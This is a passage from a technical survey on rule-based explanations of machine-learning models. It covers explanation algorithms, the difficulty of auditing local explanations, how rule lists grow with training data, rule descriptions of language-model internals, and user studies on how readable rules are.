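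Another possible explanation is less flattering. AXSGC always removes a word that doesn't favor the predicted topic over at least one other topic, so every word left in a reason is evidence for the model's prediction. Testing whether a word is in the reason therefore partly reveals what the model predicted. This would help explain how rules with about four conditions can reproduce predictions whose minimal reasons typically contain hundreds of words. Because the conditions test these reasons, nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the model first. The rules summarize the model's explanations but can't replace the model as an ordinary rule list could.

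Building rules from the local reasons also loses the guarantee of exactness. Every local reason on Cora is exact for the paper it explains, but the 77 rules built from these reasons disagree with the model on 9.3% of test papers.

### Finding a reason and auditing reasons

Anchors does not guarantee that its rules will be short. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) prove such a guarantee for a different algorithm. They assume that the model's features are yes/no, that all inputs are equally likely, and that the algorithm can run the model on any input. For most inputs, the algorithm efficiently finds a small set of features whose values almost determine the model's answer.

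The set's size depends on the model. If every decision has an exact reason with at most $c$ conditions, then for a given error the length of the algorithm's reasons is at most polynomial in $c$. Every exact reason for parity includes all the features, so the theorem does not guarantee short reasons for it.

The algorithm works as if it had a decision tree for the whole model, but it builds only the path that the input follows. At each step it estimates which remaining feature most influences the answer and fixes that feature at the input's value. A path with 20 tests can belong to a tree with a million leaves, so the algorithm can find a short reason for one decision even if a tree for the whole model would be too large to store.

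Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about checking explanations. They imagine applicants who don't trust a company and pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation is a region and a simple classifier meant to match the model there, such as a box where the answer is always "refuse". The applicants want to estimate how many explanations are wrong on more than a chosen share of their region.

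An auditor checking one explanation needs other cases that fall inside its region. If the region covers a share $\lambda$ of the population, on average only one case in every $1/\lambda$ will. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling weak evidence from many regions does not solve this in general. For any auditing method, there is a model with box-shaped explanations for which the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the smallest share that any explanation covers. With fewer cases, the method's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that works with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, apart from factors that depend on the accuracy required.

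If each box restricts each of 100 features to half its range, $\lambda$ is $2^{-100}$. With tolerances of 1%, the constants in the proof then give a bound of more than $10^{24}$ cases. For ten features, the constants are too weak to give a useful bound, but collecting 100 cases in a region that covers one input in 1,024 would take about 100,000 cases in total.

Even a simple model can require regions this small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the inner and outer spheres belong to one class and the middle one to the other. If an explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball around the point and a flat boundary inside the ball, then with $d$ features it is either wrong on at least a sixth of the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. For ten features, that limit is one point in 19,683. They say similar examples exist for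 Anchors, though they consider its rules auditable on tables with few features.

The two results are compatible because the algorithm of Blanc, Lange and Tan can choose which inputs to run through the model, while the applicants have only the cases that happen to arrive. Suppose a rule has ten conditions on yes/no features and covers one input in 1,024. Someone who can run the model can generate 738 inputs that meet all ten conditions, which is enough to estimate the rule's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Applicants who rely on random cases would need about 756,000 to collect the same 738, so a reason that is short and easy to find can still apply to too few people for outsiders to check it.

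Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. If auditors were allowed to run it on inputs of their choice, they could test 738 randomly chosen explanations with 738 inputs each. That takes about 545,000 runs, regardless of how many features the model has.

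## How rule counts grow with the amount of training data

The previous sections kept the model fixed, but banks retrain their models as applications accumulate, and the new model may need a longer list of rules than the old one. One reason is that a larger sample may contain real exceptions that a smaller one missed, such as the loan model's refusals of people in their forties with short credit histories. Another is that a larger sample contains more mistakes, which the model may also learn.

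The number of rules eventually stops growing if the data contain no mistakes and some finite list of rules is exact. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani built every decision tree that fits a set of training cases perfectly. One of their problems requires a tree with eight tests and nine leaves. Smaller trees can fit a small sample of cases, but they misclassify other inputs. The smallest tree that fits the data perfectly therefore has to grow as cases are added, until it is the right tree and no further case can contradict it.

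### One rule per case

A rule list needs at most one rule per distinct case to match a model on its training data, because a rule can specify every feature of a case. A default answer for cases that no rule covers can reduce the number further. If a model approves 9,000 of 10,000 distinct past applicants and refuses the rest, 1,000 rules for the refusals and a default of approval are enough.

This ceiling doesn't apply to inputs outside the training data, which is why Lal and Mithal's exact list for the Adult network could be longer than a list of every "yes" case in the training data.

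Wrong labels can make the number of rules grow in proportion to the data. Suppose a bank approves everyone, but its clerks record 5% of the decisions as refusals by mistake. A model that memorizes the records reproduces these mistakes. If each mistake is isolated, meaning that the model approves similar applicants all around it, any box that contains two mistakes also contains someone the model approves, so each mistake needs its own exception. An exact explanation would then need about 500 exceptions for 10,000 past applicants and 50,000 for a million, even though the bank's actual policy takes one rule.

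With a single numeric feature, about one wrong label in twenty directly follows another, so one rule can cover both. That leaves about 475 exceptions for 10,000 cases.

With more features, a list that only has to match the training cases can be much shorter. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so with ten features the smallest box around two random applicants covers on average $(1/3)^{10}$, or one part in 59,049, of the space. For at least 83% of pairs, the box contains none of the other 9,998 applicants, so one rule can cover two unrelated mistakes. But that rule would also reject new applicants in the box whom the model would approve, so it can't be part of an explanation that is exact for every input.

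Combining many trees doesn't necessarily remove memorized mistakes. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data, which has about a 63% chance of including any given applicant. If the trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only one class, about 63 of 100 trees repeat the mistake for a mislabeled applicant. The other trees outvote them for fewer than 1% of such mistakes.

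### Trees that keep growing

In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997), Oates and Jensen measured this growth on 19 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Using each of five pruning methods, they trained C4.5 trees on 5% of the available data, then 10%, and so on up to all of it, and tested each tree on held-out cases. For each dataset, they found the training size at which accuracy came within 1% of its final value and checked whether the trees kept growing beyond it.

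With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy leveled off early on 16 of the 19 datasets, but on all 16 the trees kept growing roughly in proportion to the amount of training data. The trees built when accuracy leveled off were on average 38% smaller than the final trees, and their accuracy was less than 0.2 points lower. On eight of the 16 datasets, the smaller trees were more accurate. Three of the five pruning methods failed to control the growth.

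A method can therefore appear to simplify trees just by discarding data. Oates and Jensen examined ROBUST-C4.5, which removes selected training cases before building the final tree. Much of its effect on tree size came from having fewer cases, so removing cases at random would have achieved much of the same reduction.

The 1% margin could hide some real structure, such as the 450 extra rules that reduce the error on the square's diagonal boundary from 1% to 0.1%. This explanation is less plausible for the eight datasets where the smaller trees did better.

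Oates and Jensen (1998), in *Large Datasets Lead to Overly Complex Models*, found that the output of two rule learners, C4.5rules and RIPPER, also often grew linearly with the amount of training data. However, Catlett had reported in 1991 that trees built from extremely large datasets were both larger and more accurate than trees built from half as much data.

Even where accuracy keeps improving, each improvement may take more rules than the last. In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) fitted curves to the error of C4.5 trees at different training sizes and found diminishing returns from additional data. If error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ while the tree grew in proportion to $n$, halving the error would take four times as many leaves.

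### Why the learner keeps splitting

C4.5 chooses splits that separate the classes better, even if they don't change any prediction. For example, suppose a bank refused five of 100 applicants, and a split puts four of the refusals in one group of 50 and the fifth in the other. The best prediction for both groups is still "approve", but the total entropy, which C4.5 uses to measure how mixed the classes are, falls from 28.6 bits to 27.2.

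*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that programs choosing one split at a time need a measure like this because counting errors often fails to distinguish a promising split from a useless one. But the two sides of a split almost always differ slightly by chance, so a program using such a measure can nearly always find another split that seems to help.

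Pruning is supposed to undo such splits. One method, reduced error pruning, works up from the bottom of the tree and replaces a branch with a leaf if this adds no errors on held-back cases. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (Elomaa and Kääriäinen, 2011) proves that if a branch fits pure noise, the chance of removing all of it has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the branch gets larger. Some of its smaller branches match the held-back cases by luck and survive, and when one survives, so do the splits above it. If ten small branches each had an independent 80% chance of removal, all ten would be removed 11% of the time. With 50 such branches, all of them would be removed about once in 70,000 times.

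Elomaa and Kääriäinen cite earlier work showing that rules covering only a few cases account for most of a classifier's errors, but that deleting all of them harms the other rules.

### Learners that limit their length

Recent results look very different when the learner controls the number of rules. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, October 2026) reports rule counts for two methods that add one rule at a time and give more weight to the cases that the existing rules handle badly. SLIPPER, from 1999, uses a search algorithm to find each rule. CLIPPER has a language model write each rule as a short Python function. In the version below, the language model also receives statistics from the full training set.

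SLIPPER chooses its number of rounds, which must be below 100, by cross-validation. It trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with different parts to see how many rounds work best on unseen cases. Rules that only fit noise don't help on those cases, so the test discourages them. The results cover seven datasets, with ten random training samples of each size from each dataset:

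| | 250 cases | 1,200 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER: mean rules | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| SLIPPER: median rules | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| SLIPPER: test error | 23.9% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| CLIPPER: mean rules | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| CLIPPER: median rules | 6 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| CLIPPER: test error | 24.0% | 21.9% | 21.5% |

With eight times as much data, the mean number of rules rose by only 27% for SLIPPER and 14% for CLIPPER. Proportional growth would have produced 56 rules for SLIPPER and 122 for CLIPPER. The medians rose more, though, and a few very long rule sets pull up the means. At 2,000 cases, CLIPPER's rule sets ranged from 1 rule to 74. The two methods also aren't independent evidence of slow growth, because CLIPPER uses the number of rounds that cross-validation selects for SLIPPER, with a minimum of two.

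These counts aren't directly comparable with the length of an ordinary rule set, because both methods add up the weights of all the rules that fire and compare the total with a threshold. With nine weighted rules, up to 126 different minimal combinations can be enough for a "yes", so an equivalent set of ordinary rules could need 126 rules.

CORELS, another learner in the comparison, penalizes length directly. It searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of error and a fixed penalty per rule, which Kumar and colleagues set at one percentage point. With two classes, a default prediction alone is wrong on at most half of the training cases, so a list of more than 50 rules always scores worse than the default, even with a million cases. Adding a rule to correct a single mistake among 10,000 cases reduces error by 0.01 percentage points but adds a penalty 100 times as large.

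The same penalty excludes real exceptions. If all inputs to the retrained loan model are equally likely, CORELS would leave out both the rule for newcomers asking for over 40,000, which corrects 0.5% of inputs, and the rule for people in their forties, which corrects 0.2%.

This may be one reason CORELS stopped improving at classifying economics abstracts by whether the paper used machine learning. Its error was 14.1% with 100 training abstracts and 13.3% with 750, while SLIPPER's fell from 14.0% to 8.4%. However, Kumar and colleagues also limited CORELS to two conditions per rule and 10,000 search steps.

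### Retraining a model and explaining one

Oates and Jensen, like Kumar and colleagues, trained a new classifier at each sample size and counted its rules. Both groups measured how long a tree or rule set becomes when people use it as the model, not how many rules it takes to explain an existing forest or network.

When the rules explain a fixed model, their training labels are the model's own answers, so none of them can be wrong. If the model memorized a clerk's mistaken refusal, an exact explanation has to include that refusal. For the bank whose clerks got 5% of the records wrong, a learner that filters out noise would probably return "approve everyone", which describes the bank's policy perfectly but can be wrong about the model for one applicant in twenty.

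The two kinds of growth are easy to compare for a model that gives each applicant the decision recorded for the most similar past applicant. Suppose the model uses one numeric feature, applicants are spread evenly over its range, and again 5% of the recorded decisions are mistakes. The middle column below shows the expected number of exceptions if the bank retrains the model on more cases. The last column shows how many exceptions an analyst would find by running random inputs through a fixed model trained on 10,000 cases.

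| Cases or queries | Exceptions in a model trained on that many cases | Exceptions found in the fixed model with that many queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 475 | 264 |
| 100,000 | 4,750 | 462 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 | 475 |

The count in the last column rises because the analyst's first queries miss many of the narrow ranges where the model refuses, and it levels off once the queries have found them all. With a fixed model whose boundary is slanted, more queries would keep turning up new exceptions, but these would come from the slant of the boundary, not from mistakes in the data.

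To measure how explanations of forests or networks grow, researchers would need to vary the number of cases used to train the model separately from the number of queries used to explain it. If they increased both together, they couldn't tell whether the model had become more complicated or they had only seen more of it.

### When more data shortens the list

More data can also make a model simpler, if the learner doesn't use it to divide people into ever smaller groups. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of applicants regardless of occupation, and a learner considers 100 occupations and writes a "refuse" rule for each one in which more than half of the recorded applicants were refused. With five applicants in each occupation, chance alone produces about 16 such rules. With 50 in each, the chance of getting any such rule is less than 10%, so the list usually contains only the default rule, "approve".

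A tree that keeps splitting until each group has five applicants gets no such benefit, because additional data create more groups instead of improving the estimates for existing ones. With 500 cases, it has 100 groups and about 16 false rules. With 5,000, it has 1,000 groups and about 163 false rules.

Fixing a tree's size in advance also keeps the number of rules from growing with the training data. *Optimal Generalized Decision Trees via Integer Programming* (2016) tested trees of fixed shape, including some with three levels of tests and therefore at most eight leaves. More training data usually made these trees more accurate on new cases, although the gains shrank as the gap between training and test accuracy closed.

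In Kumar and colleagues' results, the medians fell slightly between 1,200 and 2,000 cases, from 8 to 7 for SLIPPER and from 13.5 to 10.5 for CLIPPER, and the errors fell too. We would expect this if chance patterns were dropping out, but the means rose over the same range, so the evidence is weak.

More data won't remove rules caused by a learner's poor search. Van der Linden and colleagues compared ordinary trees, built one split at a time, with trees proven to be the best possible for their size. Across 180 datasets, the optimal trees offered a better trade-off between size and accuracy. The results contradicted an earlier claim that the difference between the two kinds of tree shrinks as the data grow.

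## Rule descriptions of language models

Most of the classifiers discussed so far use features such as age and income. A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If we keep only the most likely token, the model is a classifier with one class per token. With a vocabulary of 32,678 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{31}$ possible inputs of seven tokens. The number of possible inputs of 2,048 tokens has 9,246 digits.

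An exact rule list exists for a language model because its inputs have a maximum length, but writing one out is not feasible. Researchers instead use rules to approximate a model's predictions, or to describe one part of the model or its behavior on one task.

### Words, gaps and missing words

A skip-gram is a sequence of words that may have gaps between them. An example of a skip-gram rule is "If a Canadian city appears and 'speaks' comes later, predict 'English'".

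Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, used such rules to explain LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. For a network trained to detect sepsis in hospital records, 16 rules reached a fidelity of 97.9% (measured by macro-F1). A list that tested only whether skip-grams were present had 825 rules and reached 61.7%. Without discharge notes, which often name the diagnosis, 196 rules reached 77.3%. The conditions in the 16-rule list test how strongly each skip-gram influenced the network on that document, so applying the list requires running the network.

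Many of these rules depend on missing words. One of them rules out sepsis if "tachypnea", "meningitis", "urinary tract", "endocarditis" and "hyperglycemia" are all absent. Rules that only require words to be present can't replace it, because adding a word to a text never makes such a rule stop applying.

Conditions on positions can express the absence of a word, but a rule set may then need an enormous number of rules. Suppose a rule set should accept every ten-token text that doesn't contain "twitter", and each condition names the token at one position. If a rule leaves a position open, that position could hold "twitter", so a rule that is never wrong must fix all ten tokens. It then covers a single text, and the set needs about $10^{45}$ rules. An ordered list with the same kind of condition needs only eleven rules, ten that reject texts with "twitter" at a given position and a default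 that accepts the rest.

Counts also require many rules. To accept any 64-token text in which "games" appears at least three times, an unordered set needs a rule for every choice of three positions, or 41,664 rules. Comparing two counts takes even more. For texts of 21 tokens, each either A or B, "more A than B" is the majority function, which needs 352,716 rules.

### Features of GPT-2

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found all three kinds of rule inside GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied its attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add to 1. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a head's output into a small number of active features, and then tried to predict when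 each feature would be active.

A feature follows a skip-gram rule if the current token makes the head attend to an earlier token that activates the feature. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. An absence rule arises when another token draws attention away from the activating token. One feature, for the ends of web addresses, responds to "com" after "://", but "twitter" slightly suppresses it. "twitter" attracts more attention than "://", which loses influence because the attention weights must add up to 1. Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. For instance, one feature responds more strongly the more often "games" appears.

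Each rule could use any of about 604 million pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues used the model's weights to select 10,000 candidates per output feature, then ranked the candidates by their effect on that feature. They tested 100 features from each head. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but features in higher layers needed more rules, which still fit them less well.

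These rules mainly leave out conditions that require a token to be absent. Friedman and colleagues found a distracting token for most features. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained the distractor, and the feature was weaker in those texts on average.

Their test could easily miss such exceptions. It used the texts that activated a feature most strongly and random texts that didn't activate it. Few random texts contain a web address, so a rule that ignores the "twitter" exception would score almost as well as one that includes it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unlikely to include inputs that resemble the positive examples but leave the feature inactive.

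### Next-word predictions

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared language models' predictions with the statistics of their training text. The main model had 160 million weights and learned from TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories.

Each of Nguyen's rules uses up to seven recent tokens. It can keep a token, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule finds what followed "the tired dog" in the training text, and another finds what followed "the", any word, and "dog". Each rule then predicts next tokens in proportion to how often they followed.

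Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules at seven tokens. That figure seems to leave out most of the shorter rules, since the method that gives the paper's counts for one to six tokens gives 610 for seven. Each "rule" is a template that relies on tables of counts, and writing it as if-then statements would take a separate statement for every phrase it can match. Tables of all phrases up to eight tokens long could have as many as 3.8 billion rows, so the description may be much larger than the model.

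For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table shows how often the rule's most likely token matched the model's. The Wikipedia model had 1.4 billion weights.

| Rule used | TinyStories, 3 tokens | TinyStories, 7 tokens | Wikipedia, 3 tokens | Wikipedia, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest recent phrase found in the training text | 48.7% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
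| Best unbroken phrase, chosen afterwards | 52.2% | 65.6% | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| Best of all the rules, chosen afterwards | 54.3% | 78.0% | 48.8% | 65.0% |

With another measure of closeness, the best results rise to 79% and 68%, the figures Nguyen highlights. But only the top row uses a rule that someone could have picked without seeing the model's answer. At seven tokens, choosing among unbroken phrases after seeing the answer adds 9 points on both datasets. Allowing gaps and wildcards adds another 12, some of which may also come from seeing the answer first, because more candidates give more chances of a match. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations.

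A rule can also predict the same top token as the model but assign different probabilities to the other tokens. On TinyStories, even the best rule placed an average of 27% of its probability on different tokens than the model did.

The rules best matched the predictions that stayed similar when Nguyen retrained the model on the same data in a different order. During training, the model's predictions first moved toward rules based on a few tokens, then away from them and toward longer rules. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites many other studies that found that language models' predictions correlate closely with phrase statistics, especially early in training.

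### Arithmetic

A single task is easier to study than all of language. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". For each of the four basic operations, they examined 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B, the 200 most influential in each of 16 layers.

They matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but their small effects usually add up to favor the correct one. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts.

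The patterns describe the neurons only approximately. A neuron counted as a match if its overlap with a pattern exceeded 60%, so it could still miss many of the prompts that the pattern covers. The study also used only single-token numbers, which for Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000.

Predicting the model's mistakes requires knowing how strongly each neuron affects the answer, as well as which patterns the neurons match. On average, prompts that the model got wrong matched the patterns of more of these neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

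In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) automated the search for such rules in models with up to 7 billion weights. Their program replaces a neuron's output with a baseline value and learns an if-then rule for when this changes whether the model succeeds. For efficiency, it tests neurons in groups and splits a group only if it could contain an influential neuron.

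It found 1,749 influential neurons across three models and two kinds of task, including arithmetic. Only 399 of them (23%) had a rule that scored at least 0.70 on new cases, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But disabling all the neurons found for a model's arithmetic made at least 97.6% of its correct answers wrong. Finding the neurons that matter is therefore much easier than writing a rule for when each one matters.

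### Rules and the mechanism behind them

A rule list pairs inputs with outputs, while a description of the mechanism gives the steps the model uses to compute the outputs. The description is shorter than the list when the model applies the same steps to many different words.

For example, a language model can copy from earlier text, predicting "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared before. Describing this with skip-gram rules for specific words takes a separate rule for every pair of tokens, or about a billion rules for a vocabulary of 32,678. The mechanism takes two steps. The model labels each token with the one before it, then finds the token labeled "A" and outputs it. Researchers call the attention head that does the second step an induction head, and they have found such heads in real language models.

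*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovered this procedure automatically from a small model trained to copy strings. The method first rewrites a trained model as a program that behaves identically, if one kind of operation in the model is close enough to linear. This program has a variable for every path through the model, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then removes lines that have little effect and replaces learned numbers with simple operations where possible.

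For models that find the most frequent character in a string, the full program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model. Both shrank to three lines, which count each character and choose the one with the highest count. They work for strings of any length tested, up to 150 characters. An exact rule set, in contrast, grows rapidly with the length of the string, even with two letters. However, the researchers accepted a program if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs, so a short program wasn't necessarily exact. A line can also contain a whole table of numbers, as in their program for sorting.

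The method recovered programs only from models that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. It succeeded for all eight such models on algorithmic tasks and for nine of 14 on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed on all six tasks where no model could handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those models rely on heuristics for which no short program exists.

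A description of a model's mechanism can also be longer than a description of its behavior. "Add the two numbers" describes Llama3-8B's additions correctly whenever the model is right, but the mechanism involves thousands of neurons with different patterns and strengths. Explaining the wrong answers requires the longer description.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the value of knowing the mechanism in another way, by proving performance guarantees for 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Proofs that used less knowledge of the mechanism tended to be longer. But shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, so understanding the mechanism didn't remove the trade-off between length and precision.

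### From parts to a whole model

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied every attention head in four models, the largest with about 3 billion weights. They showed a language model examples of where each head attends and asked it to write a Python program that reproduces the pattern. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150. They then searched all the available programs for the best one for each head, and usually it was one written for a different head.

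For Llama-3B, the best programs' attention patterns overlapped with the real ones by 79% on average. Replacing 30% to 40% of a model's heads with programs had little effect on its answers to multiple-choice questions. But many of the easiest heads to replace attend to the first token and do little else. Deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. A substantial share of heads had no program with even 60% overlap.

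Hayes and colleagues found GPT-2's earlier layers harder to describe, while Friedman and colleagues found the later layers harder. These results are compatible because the programs reproduce only which tokens an attention head attends to. The trained weights determine what information the head passes on, and that information may be harder to describe in later layers.

None of this is a rule description of a whole frontier model. Even for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, a description with 2,048 features per head and 100 rules per feature would take about 29 million rules. It would cover only the attention heads, and beyond the first layer its conditions would refer to other features instead of words.

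Nguyen's agreement rates hardly changed with model size. They were 77.9% for a model with 160 million weights and 78.2% for one with 1.4 billion, both trained on TinyStories. This is mildly encouraging, but the stories are very simple. Nguyen expects phrase statistics to fall far short for requests such as a rhyming poem about mathematics. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

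Long answers are harder to reproduce exactly, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones. If rules match each token 78% of the time and the errors are independent, they reproduce a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time. Even rules that match 99.9% of tokens would reproduce a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time.

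## How many rules people can follow

A list of rules that is too long for one purpose can be usable for another. An applicant whom the bank refused may only need to check the rule behind the refusal. A loan officer who wants to predict the model's decision on the next applicant has to find the rule that will fire. An auditor checking whether the model ever refuses people because of their age has to consider every rule.

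Experiments suggest that people can usually do the first two with about ten short rules, although they slow down as the list grows. Questions about the whole model can be much harder, even with small trees. None of the experiments below asked readers to work through more than 20 rules, but the exact lists that Lal and Mithal extracted from small networks had 182 to 12,802 rules.

### Timing readers

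For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat. For each question, people read a description of an alien's situation and a recommended meal, then judged whether the meal fitted the rules. Because the aliens were imaginary, people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. A parallel version used symptoms and drugs.

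One experiment used explanations of 2, 6 and 10 lines. A line could contain "or", so some lines count as more than one rule. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the meal version and 3.3 seconds in the medical version, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two.

Length seems to have reduced accuracy in the study by Narayanan and colleagues, although they conclude that it had little effect. The p-values fit the reported weights only if those weights are changes in the probability of a right answer. If so, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the meal version and 14 in the medical version. Only the drop in the medical version is significant after correcting for the number of tests.

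The same group ran a follow-up a year later. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and added two kinds of question. One asked people to choose a meal that the alien would like. The other asked whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. With 2, 5 or 10 lines, each extra line added only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, and there was no sign that accuracy fell. (The text says that the effect on time was significant only in the meal version, but the p-values point to the medical one.)

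The two studies' accuracy results may differ because the studies kept different people. Both dropped participants who failed the practice questions. The first kept 161 of the 200 people recruited for its test of length. The second kept only 128 of 300, so the second study's results describe people who were already good at the task.

The kind of question mattered more than the number of lines. Questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, while eight extra lines added 8 or 9 seconds. The odds of answering a changed-fact question correctly were also a quarter of the odds for a prediction in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the meal version.

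New concepts slowed people down too. Some explanations defined a term, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news, and then used it in later rules. In the follow-up, each new concept added about 6 seconds. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition each time instead of using the new term. Shortening a list by naming groups of conditions may therefore make it slower to use.

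Lage and colleagues mention the psychologist George Miller's claim that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Someone with a rule list in front of them can check one rule at a time, so the claim doesn't limit the list to seven rules. The memory limit matters more for someone trying to think about several rules at once.

### Following one path or judging the whole tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested trees with 3 to 11 leaves, which correspond to 3 to 11 rules. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. The 69 respondents were researchers, university staff and students in computing, and 52 finished every task.

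| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say which features must change to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The first task requires following one path through the tree. The last requires comparing different leaves of the same class, for example to discover that a few birds can't fly. Experts in data mining got 89% of these questions right and students only 64%, although the largest tree had just 11 leaves. But checking a general statement was easy.

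The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needed for the answer. When respondents classified animals, they took significantly longer with one more level of depth in 13 of 18 comparisons. A person following a path can ignore the other branches, so a large tree may be easy to use for one case if its paths are short.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked business students to classify a case, check a statement against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They measured the students' accuracy, time and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students did best with decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. The students had not used any of the formats before, so the results may not carry over to experienced readers.

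*RuleMatrix* (2018) tested a longer list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, extracted from a neural network that predicts diabetes. Nine people explored the list in an interactive display and finished 12 tasks in an average of 14 minutes and 43 seconds, mostly without mistakes. They needed extra time for a task that involved searching and comparing several rules. One participant had trouble understanding that all of a rule's conditions must hold, and two asked for a way to search the rules.

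### Rules that depend on earlier rules

In an ordered list, a reader can easily misread a rule that comes late. Suppose a bank uses four rules:

| Rule as listed | What the rule means on its own |
|---|---|
| 1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve | If the applicant has a guarantor, approve |
| 2. If the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse | If the applicant missed a payment and has no guarantor, refuse |
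| 3. If income is over 60,000, approve | If income is over 60,000 and the applicant missed no payment, approve |
| 4. Otherwise, refuse | If the applicant has no guarantor and income is at most 60,000, refuse |

As written, rule 3 approves a loan for everyone who earns over 60,000, but rule 2 applies first and refuses some of them. To be correct on its own, rule 3 would have to exclude the people rule 2 refuses. It wouldn't have to exclude people with a guarantor, because rule 1 approves them anyway. In general, a rule depends on the earlier rules that give a different class and could fire on the same inputs.

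These dependencies grow quickly when the earlier rules have several conditions. A rule with three conditions doesn't apply to an applicant who fails any one of them. If a late rule depends on ten such rules not applying, there can be $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to meet that requirement. Rewriting the late rule to make sense alone could take a separate rule for each way. But a reader checking one particular applicant against the ten earlier rules has to check at most 30 conditions.

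Two experiments give some support to the idea that order makes rule lists harder to use. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared ordered lists with unordered sets in 2016, and according to Lage and colleagues, people described the model's local decision boundaries faster and more accurately with the sets. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students used five kinds of rule model to predict two cases and were least accurate with the one ordered list. The paper suggests that the "else-if" structure caused this. But in both studies, different learning programs produced the models, so the lists and sets could also differ in size and content. A fairer test would give people the same model in both forms.

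Order may even help with some tasks. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes another study in which if-then-else lists worked better than trees or tables when readers had to identify specific conditions.

### When longer rules seem better

People sometimes prefer longer rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. The workers strongly preferred the longer rules on two datasets, Quality and Mushroom. The study found no negative correlation between length and plausibility.

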